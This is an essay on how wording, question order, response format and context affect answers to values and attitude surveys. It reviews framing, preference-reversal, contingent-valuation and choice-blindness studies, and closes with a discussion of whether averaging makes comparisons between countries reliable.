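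Rugg's result has held up better than the one on communist reporters. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) describes a project that repeated both experiments in 36 samples from about ten countries. Rugg's effect appeared in all 36 samples. The reporters effect, often tested with North Korea in place of the communist countries, was statistically significant in only 36 percent of the samples, though it was clear when the researchers pooled them. The gap of 36 points in 1948 was therefore unusually large.

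Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested a smaller change in wording in 1974. They asked whether someone who wanted to make a speech against churches and religion "should be allowed to speak" or "should be allowed the freedom to speak". Support was 66 percent without "the freedom" and 72 percent with it. Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment in eleven countries and found the effect in five: the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands. They conclude that it appears only where people value freedom especially highly, which they judged from survey answers and, less convincingly, from national anthems. If they are right, the word "freedom" raised support by reminding people of something they already cared about.

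### How context enters a judgment

The psychologist Norbert Schwarz has spent much of his career explaining such results. *The Construction of Attitudes* (Schwarz and Bohner, 2001) goes through the steps of answering a question and shows how context can affect each one.

The numbers on a rating scale can change what a question means. In one experiment, people rated politicians on a scale whose lowest point was "don't think highly of him". They took this to mean having no good thoughts about him when the scale ran from 0 to 10, but having bad thoughts about him when it ran from −5 to +5. Every politician got better ratings on the second scale. Schwarz and Bohner point out that the two groups were in effect answering different questions, so the result doesn't show that people lack lasting attitudes.

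Context can also change which considerations come to mind, as in Zaller and Feldman's theory. Schwarz and Bohner add that the same thought can make a judgment more or less favorable. Americans rated the Republican Party more highly after a question reminded them that Colin Powell, a widely admired general, had joined it. They rated the party lower after a question about which party had offered to make him its presidential candidate, an offer he declined. In the first case they counted Powell as part of the party, and in the second they compared the party with him.

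The same could happen with the World Values Survey's list of acts. Someone who has just rated political violence might see cheating on taxes as minor by comparison. If she had instead just been asked about a corrupt politician's tax returns, cheating on taxes could seem worse, because she would have him in mind as a typical cheat.

People infer their own attitudes from what a questionnaire leads them to notice about themselves. In a 1975 experiment, participants ticked the statements that were true of them on a list of religious activities. Some lists had statements like "I sometimes go to church", and others had "I frequently go to church". Most people do more things sometimes than frequently, so those with the "sometimes" list ticked more statements and then described themselves as more religious.

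Schwarz defends this sensitivity to context in *Attitude Construction* (Schwarz, 2007), arguing that evaluations guide action and so should respond to the present situation. He also argues that people who construct every answer from scratch will still give the same answer twice if the same information comes to mind both times. A panel survey that repeats its questions in the same order makes this more likely, since each interview gives respondents the same reminders. We would therefore expect high retest correlations whether people store their values or work them out anew each time. Schwarz accepts that no single experiment could settle which they do.

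The evidence Schwarz reviews suggests that context affects even people with firm views. Strong attitudes resist persuasion better than weak ones, but question order affects both about equally. His explanation is that people are wary of other people's arguments but experience a thought prompted by an earlier question as their own.

### Rising prices or more jobs

Political scientists have run a wording experiment on one of the best-known measures of values, Ronald Inglehart's test of postmaterialism. Inglehart argued that people who grow up in prosperity and safety give less priority to material security and order, and more to political participation and free speech. To measure this, interviewers ask respondents to choose the most important and second most important of four goals for their country:

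- maintaining order in the nation
- giving the people more say in important government decisions
- fighting rising prices
- protecting freedom of speech

People who choose order and prices count as materialists, those who choose more say and free speech count as postmaterialists, and everyone else counts as mixed. European surveys have asked this question regularly since the 1970s, and it supplied much of the evidence that rich countries were becoming postmaterialist.

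In *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change*, Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues (1999) suspected that the list had produced much of this shift. In the early 1980s, inflation fell and unemployment rose across Western Europe. People who now worried about jobs couldn't choose that concern from the list, and anyone who didn't choose "fighting rising prices" couldn't count as a materialist. A country might therefore seem to become postmaterialist because people's economic worries had changed.

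In a 1996 experiment, half of a Canadian sample got the standard list and the other half got a list with "creating more jobs" in place of "fighting rising prices". Unemployment was 9.7 percent and inflation 1.6 percent at the time. Fifteen percent of the first group put fighting rising prices first, while 52 percent of the second put creating more jobs first. A similar experiment in Germany the next year had similar results.

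| Sample | Category | List with prices | List with jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada, 1996 | Materialist | 25% | 38% |
| | Postmaterialist | 17% | 11% |
| Western Germany, 1997 | Materialist | 26% | 43% |
| | Postmaterialist | 17% | 6% |
| Eastern Germany, 1997 | Materialist | 31% | 52% |
| | Postmaterialist | 9% | 2% |

The Germans also answered the other list about 15 minutes later in the same interview. On average, 34 percent of them changed category. Among western Germans whom the standard list had classified as postmaterialists, 69 percent fell into a different category when they answered the list that included jobs.

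Most of these changes, which occurred within a quarter of an hour, don't require anybody to have changed their mind. Suppose a woman consistently ranks the goals in the order jobs, free speech, more say, order, prices. On the standard list she picks free speech and more say, so she is classed as a postmaterialist. On the other list she picks jobs and free speech, so she is classed as mixed.

If people's rankings are fixed, changing the list can't turn a postmaterialist into a materialist, because someone who prefers both free speech and more say to order won't choose order and jobs. The reverse is also impossible. Only about 1 percent of the western Germans made either switch. This doesn't prove that the others had fixed rankings, since people who answer carelessly can also end up in a neighboring category. But while the labels "materialist" and "postmaterialist" depended on the list, the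 experiment gives little reason to think that people's priorities were unstable.

Inglehart and Abramson (1999) reply in *Measuring Postmaterialism* that the long-term shift was real. They agree that economic conditions, especially inflation, affect the answers, but say that a substantial shift toward postmaterialism remains after controlling for inflation. If the critics were right, rising unemployment should have made people look more postmaterialist. Inglehart and Abramson find that it made them look less so, which partly offset the effect of falling inflation. They also object that experiments from one or two years can't settle a claim about change over decades, and that people of very different outlooks choose the item on jobs.

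Their reply defends the trend well, but the percentages much less well. In 1996, either 25 or 38 percent of Canadians were classed as materialists, depending on which economic worry the researchers put on the list, and there is no better reason to accept one figure than the other. Using the same list in every country doesn't remove the problem, because people in one country may worry about prices when people in another worry about jobs.

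### Six hundred lives

The wording experiments so far changed what the question was about, or at least what it brought to mind. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tried to change only the description. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans, and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group read these options:

- Program A: 200 people will be saved.
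- Program B: there is a 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved and a 2/3 chance that nobody will.

The other group read these:

- Program C: 400 people will die.
- Program D: there is a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 will.

If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die, so programs A and C are the same. B and D are also the same. Yet 72 percent chose A over B, and only 22 percent chose C over D. Most people preferred the certain outcome when the options described lives saved, but preferred the gamble when they described deaths. Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in judgment caused by describing the same options in different words.

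*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 published experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants, to estimate how large such effects usually are. The effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary within a group. When different people saw the two versions, the average d was 0.50.

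This figure is probably too high, because researchers and journals tend not to publish weak results. Small studies with small effects were scarce in the data, and many results were just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues added 93 imaginary studies to fill the gaps, which lowered the average to d = 0.22. This correction is rough, since nobody knows what the missing studies would have found.

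### How many people a frame affects

To see what these numbers mean for a choice like the disease problem, suppose that people's leanings toward the certain option follow a bell curve, that everyone above some point on the curve chooses that option, and that the two options are about equally popular overall. The three effect sizes then work out as follows.

| Effect | Choosing the certain option in one frame | In the other frame | Difference |
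| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d = 0.50, the published average | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| d = 0.22, after correction | 54% | 46% | about 9 points |
| The original disease problem (d of about 1.35) | 72% | 22% | 50 points |

So framing changes the answers of at least 20 in 100 people based on the published average effect, and at least 9 in 100 after the correction. The effect in the famous example is much larger than is typical.

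These are minimums because some people may go against the trend. In the disease problem, 50 percent might choose A in one version and D in the other, while nobody switches from B to C. But the results would be the same if 72 percent switched from A to D and 22 percent from B to C. The share of people whose choice depends on the wording could therefore be anywhere from 50 to 94 percent. McDonald and colleagues criticize an earlier review for treating the difference between groups as the share of people affected, which led it to conclude that framing leaves about 80 percent of moral intuitions unchanged.

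The pooled data also cover a narrow range of cases. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues compared by scenario, 207 came from the disease problem or a close variant, such as one with a different catastrophe. Effects were similar when no lives were at stake (d = 0.43, against 0.51 when they were), but only 25 results came from such scenarios. The effect might be larger or smaller for a question about divorce or obedience.

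To find out how many individuals a frame affects, researchers have to show the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of moral framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They conclude that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

Studies like theirs can exaggerate framing effects if they count every changed answer as one, because people change some answers even when the wording stays the same. The same two philosophers found this when they repeated sacrificial dilemmas after a week. Such studies can also miss an effect, because a participant who recognizes the second version may repeat her earlier choice just to be consistent.

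### Does a changed answer show an error?

McDonald and colleagues use their results in an argument about moral intuition. If people approve of an option under one description but not under a morally equivalent one, at least one of those judgments is wrong, even if we can't tell which. A way of judging that often produces such conflicts is unreliable, and we shouldn't trust it without independent support. How much unreliability is too much depends on the stakes.

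The argument works only if the two descriptions are equivalent, which some critics doubt. In 2006 Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued that a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions can itself convey information. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears the phrase has some evidence that it was. Similarly, an official who says that a program will save 200 people may seem to be recommending it. Saying that 200 people "will be saved" also leaves some hope that others will survive, which saying that 400 "will die" does not. Someone who hears the descriptions that way has a good reason to prefer A to C.

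McDonald and colleagues answer that this objection has to be checked case by case and doesn't affect frames that are equivalent. That is fair, but so much of their evidence comes from a single problem that an ambiguity in that problem would weaken most of it. The objection is less helpful to people using survey results, because if respondents read a recommendation into a question, their answers are reasonable but still don't show what they would have said without that recommendation.

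Some respondents may also be indifferent. Both programs lead to 400 deaths on average, so a person could think neither is better and choose based on the wording. Neither choice would be a mistake, but her answer isn't evidence that she prefers certainty to risk.

In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe, 2021), the philosopher Joshua Knobe argues that moral and philosophical judgments don't shift with every change of circumstance. Early experiments suggested large differences between cultures and situations, but he argues that later and better evidence mostly hasn't shown them. He had expected the opposite and says he can't explain the results.

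Knobe doesn't claim that the intuitions are correct. In one large cross-cultural study, 47 percent of participants said people could have free will even if earlier events determined everything they did, and 53 percent said they couldn't. About half of them must be wrong, whichever answer is right. This split could arise because cultures disagree, or because people in every culture are drawn to both answers. Knobe calls the second possibility a stable tension.

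Framing effects can be stable in this sense. Rugg's effect appeared in all 36 samples, and many researchers have replicated the disease problem. The wording changes the answers in a predictable way, probably because most people respond both to the thought of saving lives for certain and to that of condemning others to die. Knobe therefore gives us reason to doubt that answers change with every passing influence, but they could still depend on the wording. His evidence is also about philosophical questions, whereas the large national differences in values surveys concern matters such as religion and sexuality, where similar stability is much less plausible.

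### Frames that add a reason

A framing effect casts more doubt on an answer when the frame changed it without giving people a reason to change it than when the frame reminded them of something they would want to take into account.

| Change to the questionnaire | What it probably did | Is that a reason to answer differently? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking about American reporters before communist ones | Brought fairness to mind | Yes, for anyone who cares about treating both sides alike |
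| "Forbid" instead of "not allow" | Drew attention to the loss of liberty | Yes, but it applies equally to both wordings |
| Jobs instead of prices on the list | Offered a goal that was missing | Yes, because the choice is different |
| A scale from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10 | Changed what the lowest rating meant | No, although a different number may be correct |
| "Sometimes" instead of "frequently" in a list of religious acts | Made people seem more devout to themselves | No |
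| Deaths instead of lives saved | Made the same outcome feel worse | No, if the respondent agrees that it is the same |

A relevant reminder can bring an answer closer to a person's considered values. Someone who believes in fairness but had never thought about reporters on the other side has a better basis for her answer after being asked about American reporters in Russia. Her answer changes with the order of the questions, but she might well endorse the one she gives after the reminder. By contrast, someone who always reads about the disease in terms of deaths may choose the gamble every time, yet be unable to defend that choice when she sees the same outcomes described as lives saved.

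The 73 percent in the reporters experiment still can't be taken as the public's considered view, because people can be even-handed by admitting both sides' reporters or by admitting neither. Asking about unions first made Americans more willing to let businesses contribute to campaigns, but asking about businesses first made them less willing to let unions contribute. Respondents' sense of fairness led them to treat the two alike, and the order of the questions influenced whether they said yes to both or no to both. A better test would be to ask each person both questions at once, point out that either pair of answers is consistent, and ask which pair they prefer and why.

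## Experiments in which asking appears to create the preference

Wording experiments change how a question describes things. Other experiments keep the description the same and change only the form of the answer, for instance by asking people to choose between two options or to put a price on each. Someone who already prefers one option should choose it and also give it the higher price. Procedure invariance is the principle that equivalent ways of asking should rank options in the same order.

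*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) compares asking people what they prefer with weighing objects. A pan balance shows which of two objects is heavier, and a scale gives the weight of each. Both instruments put the objects in the same order because the objects have weights before anyone measures them. If two ways of asking produce different orders, people may not have had a ranking until somebody asked for one. Psychologists use the term "constructed preference" for a preference that people form while answering.

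### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of gambles like this one:

| | Win | Lose | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safer bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | gain of $3.95 |
| Riskier bet | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | gain of $3.94 |

In their first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each of six pairs. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They chose the safer bet 51 percent of the time but put the higher price on the riskier bet 88 percent of the time. In every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students put the higher price on the riskier one.

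Carelessness doesn't explain these contradictions, because it should have caused many in both directions. Students who chose the safer bet priced the riskier one higher in 83 percent of cases, but students who chose the riskier bet priced the safer one higher in only 6 percent. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either. They rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the ratings were just as high when they went on to contradict themselves.

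Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two bets. When people set a price, they start with the amount they could win and lower it to account for the chance of losing. A $16 starting point needs a much larger adjustment than a $4 one, and people usually stop too soon, so the students priced the riskier bets $3.56 above their average result. A choice between two bets has no natural starting amount, so the odds can have more influence.

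A person with these preferences can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose she values the riskier bet at $7 and the safer one at $3.90, but would rather play the safer one. An experimenter could sell her the riskier bet for $7, let her swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $3.90. She would be $3.10 poorer and own neither bet, and the experimenter could repeat the trades.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also ran a version in which 14 students played the bets for money. The students made every choice and set every price three times, and had a chance to reconsider. They still priced the riskier bet higher in 56 percent of the cases in which they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein afterwards interviewed a student who had chosen a safer bet all three times. He had priced it at 400 points each time, and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with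 his bids and choices.

### Economists try to remove the effect

Standard economic theory assumes that people have a ranking and choose whatever is highest on it. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott therefore ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They considered thirteen reasons why the results might not matter, including that people might behave oddly around psychologists. The reversals persisted even when they offered special incentives, let people say that they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions. Other economists raised the stakes and put the cash on a desk in front of the participants, which made reversals less frequent but didn't eliminate them. According to Slovic, researchers finally eliminated them in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

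A reversal might also mean that people's preferences run in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. To check this, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman added a third option, a sum of cash between the two prices a person had named. Someone who prices a bet at $7 but would rather have $5 than play it has overpriced the bet, and her preferences need not be circular. In their 1990 experiment, 10 percent of reversals were circular, and the other 90 percent violated procedure invariance. Nearly two-thirds of all reversals came from overpricing the riskier bet.

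Reversals happen partly because prices and winnings are both in dollars, which draws attention to the winnings. When the prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week of free movies, the rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent.

Reversals also occur when nobody has to put a price on a gamble. In one experiment, 67 percent of people chose a road safety program that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people did a matching task, in which they saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4 percent would choose the program that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that people give more weight to the most important feature when they choose than when they match. "It saves more lives" is an easy reason to find and defend when choosing, but to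 match the programs people have to consider how much money a life is worth.

This result is more relevant to values surveys than the gambles are. In the World Values Survey, people choose between freedom and equality, and they may pick whichever sounds nobler. If they had to say how much equality would make up for a given loss of freedom, some might favor the other value.

### Eighty dollars for any number of birds

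Governments sometimes need to know what clean air or a wild species is worth to the public, although nobody sells either. In a contingent valuation survey, economists describe an imaginary market and ask people what they would pay. People's preferences can reverse between choosing and pricing, much as they do with gambles. When Julie Irwin and colleagues asked about cleaner air and a better computer, 41 percent of people chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer.

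In 1992 William Desvousges and colleagues told people that migrating birds were drowning in oil ponds, and asked what they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. Some people read that 2,000 birds died each year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The amount per bird fell from 4 cents to about 0.04 cents. Researchers call this insensitivity to scope, since the size of the problem hardly affects the answer.

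Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, suggest that people picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and that their answer expresses how bad they feel about that bird. Their mental image doesn't include the number of birds. The paper reports similar results from other surveys, including one in which people in four western American states said they would pay only 28 percent more to protect all 57 of the states' wilderness areas than to protect one.

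Defenders of these surveys blame poor technique, and some argue that people want less of a good once they have some of it. Kahneman and colleagues find the second argument implausible because it would mean that cleaning a few of Ontario's lakes nearly satisfies the public's wish for clean lakes. They agree that people notice numbers more when they see several quantities one after another. But even then, people add size to their feeling about a typical case as one more feature, when they should multiply the value by it. In a survey about drinking water, people were willing to pay only four times as much when the risk was about 600 times as large.

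Kahneman and colleagues conclude that these dollar amounts express attitudes rather than prices. In one study they describe, 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum each judged some of 37 public issues. Each visitor gave only one kind of answer: what they would pay, how strongly they supported action, how important the problem was, or how satisfying it would be to contribute. The issues ranked similarly on all four measures, with correlations between .76 and .87, close to the measures' own reliabilities of .85 to .90. People who say $80 and people who say "very important" are apparently expressing much the same feeling. But the correlations are between group averages, so individuals may be much less consistent.

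Values surveys use ratings, so they avoid having to turn a feeling into dollars, but ratings also depend on comparisons. Kahneman and colleagues asked 100 people to rate the importance of damage to coral reefs and of a rise in multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly. Half rated the reefs first and half the cancer.

| Average importance | Rated first | Rated second, after the other problem |
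| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage to coral reefs | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Myeloma among the elderly | 3.24 | 4.26 |

The reefs rank above the cancer in the first ratings but below it in the second. This is probably because people who see only one problem compare it with others of the same kind, and coral reefs are a major environmental issue while this cancer is a minor public health issue. Once people see both problems, they remember that they generally care more about health. The sample was small, but the experiment shows that ratings can change order even when no prices or gambles are involved.

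### Ready-made and derived values

*Value Elicitation*, a 1991 article by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, describes a range of views about what people bring to such questions. At one end, people have articulated values, meaning that they already have an answer to nearly anything a researcher could ask. At the other end, they have only a few basic values, such as wanting to be fair and to keep their families safe. They have to work out answers to less familiar questions from these, and may do so badly. On this view, a woman who cares about animals and about her household budget doesn't yet have an amount she would pay for nets over oil ponds.

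Fischhoff thought that the right view depends on the topic. People are more likely to have articulated values on matters they know from experience, that affect them personally and that they have discussed with others, and less likely to if the consequences are uncertain or hard to compare. A lifelong churchgoer probably has a ready answer about how important God is in her life. She may have to work out how justifiable she thinks euthanasia is, even though she has known for years what she thinks about suffering and about killing.

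Someone who works out an answer may also be answering a different question from the one the researcher meant. Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick, in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment*, note that people add details to a sparse question to make it real enough to answer, and leave details out of a complicated one. If they don't believe the survey's description, they may judge a different proposal from the one it describes. Someone who doubts that nets would save any birds might say she would pay nothing for them, however much she cares about birds.

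Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, accept that people have strong values about nature but deny that they hold these values as amounts of money. They cite an air quality survey in which 35 percent of people either refused to name a price or said zero, though their answers on other scales showed that they valued the improvement strongly. In another experiment, people compared the social harm of deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. Both groups gave almost the same multiples of the standard, with a death from alcohol rated at .91 in the first group and .89 in the second. The dollar values implied by their answers therefore differed by a factor of about 100.

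Gregory and colleagues conclude that survey designers should work more like architects, who help people build an answer they can defend, than like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. Designers would first find out which aspects of an environmental problem matter to people, then help them weigh these aspects against each other before arriving at a total. This takes much longer than an ordinary survey. It also gives the designer more influence over the result, and another careful designer might help the same person build a different answer.

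### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

The 100-fold gap in the value of a death came from the researchers' own standard. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tried to produce similar gaps with numbers that obviously had nothing to do with the goods. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. The students had a real chance of having to buy one of the products at a price they had accepted.

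Students whose numbers were in the lowest fifth would pay $16 for the keyboard on average, compared with $56 for those in the highest fifth. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. They knew which product they preferred, but apparently not how much either was worth to them.

In another experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant noise and then named the payment they would need to hear it again. Those first asked about a payment of 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, while those first asked about 10 cents wanted 40. Everyone wanted more for longer noises, with averages of 28 cents for ten seconds, 49 for thirty and 66 for a minute. The gap between the groups didn't close over nine rounds of the same noise. Someone who saw only one person's prices might take their orderly pattern for a settled preference. Ariely and colleagues call this combination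 of orderly prices and an arbitrary starting point coherent arbitrariness.

The first number students saw had a lasting influence. In a later experiment, 44 students priced three different noises, answering a question about 10, 50 or 90 cents before each one, in either rising or falling order. For the third noise, students who had started with 90 cents and just seen 10 asked for 63 cents on average, while those who had started with 10 and just seen 90 asked for 45.

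These effects have not replicated well. In 2014, Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List asked 116 people how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. The higher starting number raised their prices by 29 percent, compared with 50 percent in the original experiment. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis found no effect when participants could see that the numbers were random. In Amsterdam, 316 people rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price for a bottle of wine. Those with high rolls then asked for about 5 percent more than those with low rolls, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

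Starting numbers still have clear effects when people might take them for hints. Some people may even have taken the social security numbers for hints, since about a third of the participants in a different experiment that used them said they had thought the numbers were informative. So people who don't know what something is worth to them will probably use a suggested number, but there is little evidence that just any random number would influence them. The effect of apparent hints still matters for values surveys, because survey questions contain many of them, such as the range of a scale.

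In an experiment with noises of up to ten minutes, the students with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 on average to listen, and those with low ones asked for $3.55. The students also ranked 11 annoyances, including missing a bus, finding that the milk had gone bad and listening to the noise for five minutes. Their numbers didn't affect how annoying they ranked the noise, so the numbers had less influence than the prices alone suggest.

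### Defending an answer one didn't give

Unlike the experiments above, *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) presented people with answers they had not given. Participants filled in a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies. The form used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers by altering the statements they had rated, so a person who had agreed with a statement then found her mark of agreement beside its opposite. The researchers asked participants to read some of the statements aloud, including the altered ones, and discuss their answers.

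Participants accepted about half of the reversed answers as their own, and 69 percent missed at least one of the two changes. According to Scientific American, 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of at least one of their original views. Hall and colleagues had earlier found the same effect, which they call choice blindness, when people chose between faces or between tastes. Hall said the survey showed how open and flexible people can be.

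Nobody seems to have repeated the moral survey directly, though several groups have reproduced the basic effect. In the original experiment with faces, people noticed 13 percent of the swaps. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that participants in Singapore noticed 16.9 percent at the time. Their preferences also shifted toward the face they had been led to believe they chose, but the shift lasted only minutes and was gone when researchers retested them days or weeks later.

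How often people notice a swap depends heavily on the method. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 participants detected 40.5 percent of the changes researchers made to their ratings. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, only about 10 percent of adolescents pointed out a swap immediately, but more than half reported it when researchers asked later. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) adds evidence, partly from pupil measurements, that people can detect a swap without reporting it. Some participants may keep quiet because they think they made a mistake, or because it would be awkward to contradict a form in their own handwriting.

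So the figure of 69 percent probably overstates how many people had lost track of their moral views. But a wish to avoid embarrassment doesn't explain why about half of the participants gave clear reasons for a view they had rejected minutes earlier, since they could have mumbled instead. Their arguments aren't very surprising if Zaller and Feldman are right that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. A person who opposes government surveillance knows that it can catch criminals, and can say so when her form seems to show that she favors it. Giving good reasons fluently for a view is therefore weak evidence that someone has long held it.

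### The reply that people discover what they prefer

Plott, who had failed to remove the reversals in 1979, argued in 1996 that people discover their preferences. In his view, people in an unfamiliar situation act on impulse and understand little of what is at stake. With practice, feedback and a reason to care, their choices come to reflect what they wanted all along. He argued that most psychology experiments test people at the start of this process, so the results show confusion rather than an absence of preferences.

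The markets in which reversals disappeared support Plott. But those markets also penalized inconsistency, and a person can learn to avoid the penalty without learning anything about what she wants. A better test would start people from different arbitrary points and see whether their valuations converge with experience. Ariely and colleagues tried something like this by having groups of six to eight students bid against each other for payments to hear noises. Bids converged within each group, but groups that had started with a question about 10 cents didn't converge with those that had started with a dollar. Students earned 8 cents per noise in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups. Nine rounds is a short time, but the students seem to have learned what their neighbors were asking rather than what the noise was worth to them.

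Itamar Simonson, known for his work on constructed preferences, argued in 2008 that people also have inherent preferences, which don't depend on how anyone asks. Someone who has never eaten a mango may already be disposed to love them. She will discover this preference at the first bite, but until then she can't report it, and she would make up her answer to a survey about mangoes from whatever she has heard. Experiments with closely matched options tend to miss preferences like this, because context determines the choice when a person likes the options about equally.

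Simonson's argument works best for tastes, which experience can settle. It is harder to say what experience could settle a belief that tradition matters more than independence. Living in a traditional community might show someone whether she enjoys it, but people can enjoy a way of life that they think is wrong.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, think people construct preferences when they are new to a subject and develop stable ones with experience. They gave 84 students different kinds of practice with unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and the points each one earned. One group only read descriptions of the noises, a second also heard them, a third chose between pairs in which one noise was plainly better, and a fourth chose between pairs that required a trade-off, such as a louder noise for more points. All the students then chose one noise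 from each of 45 pairs of new noises. Preferences stabilized fastest among the students who had faced trade-offs. In two further experiments, making choices and repeating them also helped preferences stabilize.

By this account, a nurse who has often had to choose between honesty and comfort should have steadier priorities than someone who has only been told that both are good. But the students in the noise experiments of 2003 were also consistent after their first answer, and that answer depended partly on a number the researchers had picked. Practice with trade-offs can teach a person what matters to her, or it can turn an accidental early choice into a habit, and stable choices alone don't show which has happened.

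### From prices to life values

Most of these experiments were about things people rarely think about, such as the price of a noise. Values surveys cover family, religion and obedience, which people have lived with for decades. Many of these topics are close to the articulated end of Fischhoff's range. The findings about prices therefore give little reason to think that people make up their whole outlook during an interview.

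The order of a person's values also deserves more trust than the level of her ratings. People agreed about which deaths were worse even when the values they put on them differed by a factor of 100, and social security numbers affected the price people put on a noise but not where they ranked it among other annoyances. This is another reason to use Schwartz's corrected scores rather than the raw ratings.

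The way researchers ask can also change how people rank options, as the gambles and the coral reefs show. But Lichtenstein and Slovic matched their bets to be worth nearly the same, and a change of method is much less likely to reverse a ranking when one option is far ahead. Someone who puts kindness well above power will probably do so however researchers ask, while someone who puts security only slightly above tradition might not. Survey respondents also rate all 21 portraits within a few minutes, so they can judge each one against the same set, which the people who saw only the reefs couldn't do. Researchers could check how much the method matters by having the same people rate values one at a time, choose between pairs of them, and say how much of one they would give up for another.

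Scope insensitivity probably affects answers to values surveys too, but the surveys can't detect it because their ratings leave out quantities. A woman may say she is very much like a person who wants justice even for strangers. Her answer doesn't show whether she would give up more to protect a million strangers than a thousand, and she may never have had to decide.

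## Whether differences between countries are differences in values

People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice, and the wording of a question can change what they say. But comparisons between countries use averages, which can be accurate even when the individual answers are not. This is the best defence of values surveys, and it is convincing for random errors, which tend to cancel out in an average.

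### What averaging removes

Take one of the World Values Survey's ten-point questions about how justifiable an act is. Suppose each answer is the person's usual view plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is a lot of noise for such a scale. The noise left in a country's average, called its standard error, is

standard error = 2 / √(number of respondents)

With 1,200 respondents, noise in individual answers typically shifts a country's average by about 0.06 points. It shifts the gap between two such countries by about 0.08 points, so a gap of 2 points is about 24 times the typical effect of noise. Sampling adds more error, because people really do differ and chance affects who gets interviewed. But even if the answers have a total standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the gap rises only to 0.12.

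The same arithmetic explains how countries' positions on the cultural map can correlate above .9 between waves even though individuals often contradict themselves. Noise might make up half of the variation in individual answers but, if the true country averages have a standard deviation of 1 point, only about 0.3 percent of the variation in the measured averages. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, a reply on a critic's blog, Welzel (2016) therefore calls averages "an especially reliable reality level".

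Random answering tends to hide differences between countries. Suppose that 80 percent of people in each of two countries have no view on an issue and answer by tossing a coin. The other 20 percent all approve in the first country and all disapprove in the second. A survey will find about 60 percent approval in the first country and 40 percent in the second, although the people with views disagree completely.

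### Errors that a whole country shares

Averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, adds another kind:

answer = value + shift + noise

The shift is the same for everyone in a country, so the national average shifts by the same amount. Interviewing 120,000 people instead of 1,200 would cut the standard error from 0.06 to 0.006 but would not reduce the shift.

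Translation can shift a country's answers. A translator might have to choose between a word close to "excusable" and one close to "right", and the word closer to "excusable" would probably raise everyone's rating of divorce. Response style, a habit of using a scale in a certain way, can do the same. Sokolov imagines two countries where most people favor something equally and would average about 3.5 on a four-point scale. If people in one country like extreme answers and people in the other avoid them, the averages could approach 4 and 3, a gap of a third of the scale's range without any difference in opinion. Sokolov adds that real differences in response style between countries are often not large. Schwartz's correction, which subtracts each person's average answer, removes the effect of a habit of agreeing with everything but not of a habit of picking the extremes.

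Fear is a more serious problem for questions about sex, religion and government. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a man who sees nothing wrong with it has good reason to tell an interviewer that it is never justifiable. Suppose 40 percent of people would honestly answer 6 and everyone else would answer 1 (never justifiable), for an average of 3. If half of the tolerant group answered 1 instead, the average would fall to 2. For fear to produce a 2-point gap, the whole group would have to answer 1.

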